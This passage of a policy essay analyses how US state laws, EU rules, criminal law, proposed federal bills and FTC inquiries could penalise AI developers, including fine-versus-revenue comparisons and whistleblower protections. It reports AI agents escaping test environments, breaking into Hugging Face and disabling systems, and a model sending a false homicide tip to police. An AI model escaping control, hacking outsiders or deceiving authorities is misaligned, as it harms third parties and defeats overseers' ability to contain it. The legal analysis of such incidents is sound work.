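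None of the three state laws makes it a violation simply to train or release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer tests an agent in a badly sealed environment, and the agent gets out and disables a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The state could seek a penalty on three grounds:

- For the unsafe test itself, but only if the developer's framework had promised better isolation.
- For a false statement, if the developer had claimed that its tests were properly sealed. It has a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable.
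- For a missing report, if the developer didn't tell the state about the incident in time.

A developer with a vague framework therefore runs less risk of a penalty for unsafe conduct than one that makes precise promises. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

EU law goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission can fine a company for poor safety work as well as for poor paperwork. It can also fine a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. In each case the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

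New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor had pressed for lower penalties, and an article in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the final amounts modest.

Illinois' bill passed the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Their support might mean that they already do most of what the law requires, or that they would rather have similar laws across states than fifty different ones, but it doesn't suggest that they expect the fines to do them much harm.

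### How the fines compare with revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year, so actual 2026 revenue could be quite different.

A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. The table shows the expected penalty for one violation at three detection probabilities, assuming the authority always imposes the maximum.

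| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it | 5% detection | 30% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7.5 minutes | $50,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| $3 million | 23 minutes | $150,000 | $900,000 | $2.4 million |
| $2.1 billion (3% of turnover) | 11 days | $105 million | $630 million | $1.68 billion |

Suppose the company could finish a safety test by delaying a release for a week, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A $3 million fine wouldn't make the delay worthwhile even if the state caught every violation. The maximum EU fine would make it worthwhile if the chance of being caught were above about 0.6%.

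That comparison somewhat overstates the EU fine. The Commission can impose much less than the maximum, and it calculates the 3% from the previous financial year's turnover. If a developer's turnover was $20 billion in that year, the maximum fine would be $600 million, even if its revenue has since tripled.

State fines could also add up, because the limits apply to each violation. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents. If a developer failed to report 80 incidents that met the legal definition, California could seek up to $80 million, or about ten hours of revenue. New York's scale would allow up to $238 million. But the definition is narrow and would exclude many lesser incidents.

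An attorney general can also use older laws. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large when there are many violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the same law.

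### What criminal law already covers

SB 53 creates no new crimes. One draft of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have expanded the crime of perjury, according to a summary on LegiPlex. The governor vetoed the final bill in 2024.

Ordinary federal criminal law still applies to AI companies. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully lies to federal officials about an important matter within their responsibility can go to prison for up to five years. This probably covers lying to CAISI about a model's abilities, even though the testing is voluntary. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

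In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former head of security, Joe Sullivan, of concealing a crime and obstructing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Hackers had stolen data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He would probably have faced no charges if he had reported the breach.

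Laws against computer intrusion are harder to apply to AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an engineer tells an agent to break into a rival's network, the engineer has committed the crime, using the agent as a tool. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently chose the target themselves. A court couldn't convict the agents because they aren't people, and the law attributes employees' crimes to a company, but the agents aren't employees.

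A similar difficulty came up in October, when one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. A person who knowingly sent a false tip could face charges. But if no employee wanted the model to send it, perhaps nobody intended to deceive the police.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove intent by showing that a defendant knew a result was practically certain. Suppose agents escape in 2 of every 1,000 test runs. An engineer who starts one run expects it to stay contained, but a company that does 1,000 runs has about an 86% chance of at least one escape. The company still doesn't know when an escape will happen or whom the agent will attack. A court might call this reckless, but recklessness doesn't prove that anyone intended to enter a particular computer.

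The case becomes stronger after the first few escapes. A manager who strongly suspects that agents are attacking outsiders and deliberately avoids the logs may count as knowing about the attacks. But the fear of creating such evidence can discourage a company from monitoring its agents, as Arlen pointed out about corporate policing in general.

### Proposals to punish executives

Several bills in Congress would make it easier to prosecute developers.

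| Bill | Main sponsors | What could lead to criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Murphy (Democrat) | Hacking by an AI agent, under certain conditions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders (independent) and Representative Casar (Democrat) | Recklessly breaking the bill's bans and rules |
| Frontier Act | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Disobeying an order to suspend or restrict AI development |
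| GUARD Act | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (Democrat), with others | Making AI for minors that solicits or produces sexual content |

The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses intent most directly. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would also be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and it didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

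The words "reason to know" would stop a developer from protecting itself by not testing its models for hacking skills. But they might let a jury convict someone who didn't know about the danger. Developers would also have to guess which safeguards a court would later consider reasonable, since the industry has few settled standards.

The Sanders–Casar bill proposes the longest prison sentences. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could receive up to 20 years, and that their companies could lose assets and permission to operate. The bill was still in committee when that article was published. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* predicts strong opposition from Democrats close to business and Republicans allied with President Trump.

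Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could order a company to stop work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties. Prosecutors would have an easier case under this kind of law, because they would only need to show that the company disobeyed an order, not that anyone foresaw a particular attack. Trump has dismissed executives' calls for AI regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress shouldn't rush (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

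The GUARD Act concerns a narrower harm, the danger AI chatbots pose to children. Its sponsors include senators from both parties, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would leave the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

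Another model is food and drug law, which lets courts convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation, even without proof of intent. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. A similar rule for AI would avoid arguments about what an executive knew about an AI agent's plans. But a court may be less willing to impose years in prison on that basis than a small fine.

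### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating AI companies over safety, CBS News reports in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). According to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026), the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed.

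Two weeks later the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget adds that the FTC has asked for marketing materials and reportedly intends to seek testimony from top executives. The agency could then compare the companies' statements to customers with their own records.

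The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek civil penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. So the current inquiry may matter most if it leads to an order that the FTC is willing to enforce. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it, according to Engadget.

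State officials have moved faster. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October, one day before news of the subpoenas broke. The RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 weren't yet in force, so neither could have supported a claim.

Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. He also promoted his liability bill at a Homeland Security Committee hearing on September 30. A Senate committee can't fine a company, but it can demand documents and put executives under oath. A witness who knowingly lies to the committee about something important commits a crime, and proving such a lie is much easier than proving intent behind an agent's attack.

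### Protection for employees who report

Most of these cases will depend on people inside the companies, because outsiders rarely know what a manager knew. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers or the developer's violations of SB 53, and it forbids contracts that would prevent either kind of report.

Under the law, an employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and has to consider whether the retaliation might deter other employees from reporting.

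When safety staff make a report through a large developer's anonymous internal channel, the developer must tell them every month what it is doing about it. The developer must also share these reports with its directors and officers each quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses.

SB 53's special whistleblower rules have two limits that could matter a lot. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not qualify. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) reports that relief is also limited to court orders and lawyers' fees. California's general whistleblower law partly fills both gaps. It protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, and SB 53 lets employees combine its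 remedies with those of other laws.

The Illinois act copied much of SB 53's whistleblower protection and added the state's emergency management agency as a place to report. Its section on safety staff omits California's rule on the burden of proof, but the act also amended the state's general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations.

New York's final law has no whistleblower section, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The state's ordinary labour law still protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

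None of the three AI laws pays employees for reporting. Even if one paid a third of a $3 million fine, the employee would receive $1 million, less than the $1.5 million in lost earnings in the earlier example of a False Claims Act whistleblower, and would receive nothing if the case failed. To attract whistleblowers, an AI law would need larger penalties or a fixed reward.

### Punishment and irreversible harm

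Critics of relying on punishment argue that if an AI system caused a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, a fine afterwards would achieve nothing, and there might be no court left to impose it. They also argue that an executive who accepts a small risk of dying in such a disaster is unlikely to be more afraid of prison.

Even a less extreme disaster could exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose skipping a test saves a company $13 million and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. The company gains by skipping the test, as in Shavell's case of a firm that can't pay for the accident it causes.

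Supporters can answer that courts can punish developers before a disaster happens, just as they can punish drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone. If inspectors discovered 30% of skipped tests, a fine of about $43 million would remove the gain from skipping this test, even for an executive who thought a disaster was impossible. The state laws' $3 million limit is too low for that, while the EU's maximum is more than enough.

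Penalties work only if regulators know which precautions matter. A developer could file every report on time, pass every required test and still train a dangerous model, because nobody had thought of the test that would have revealed the danger. Penalties may make that more likely if safety staff spend their time on legally required tests and stop looking for new problems.

The threat of prison can still be useful before a disaster. A company might treat a fine as a business expense, but executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so they have a personal reason to obey if the government orders them to shut down a dangerous model. But the order has to come in time, and somebody has to be able to check that the company has shut the model down.

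Severe punishment could also make an emergency worse. If an agent escapes, other companies and public authorities may have only hours to contain it. A manager who fears 20 years in prison has a reason to spend those hours calling lawyers or deleting records. A much lower penalty for anyone who reports an escape immediately would reduce that temptation, but it would also reduce the punishment for the careless work that let the agent escape.
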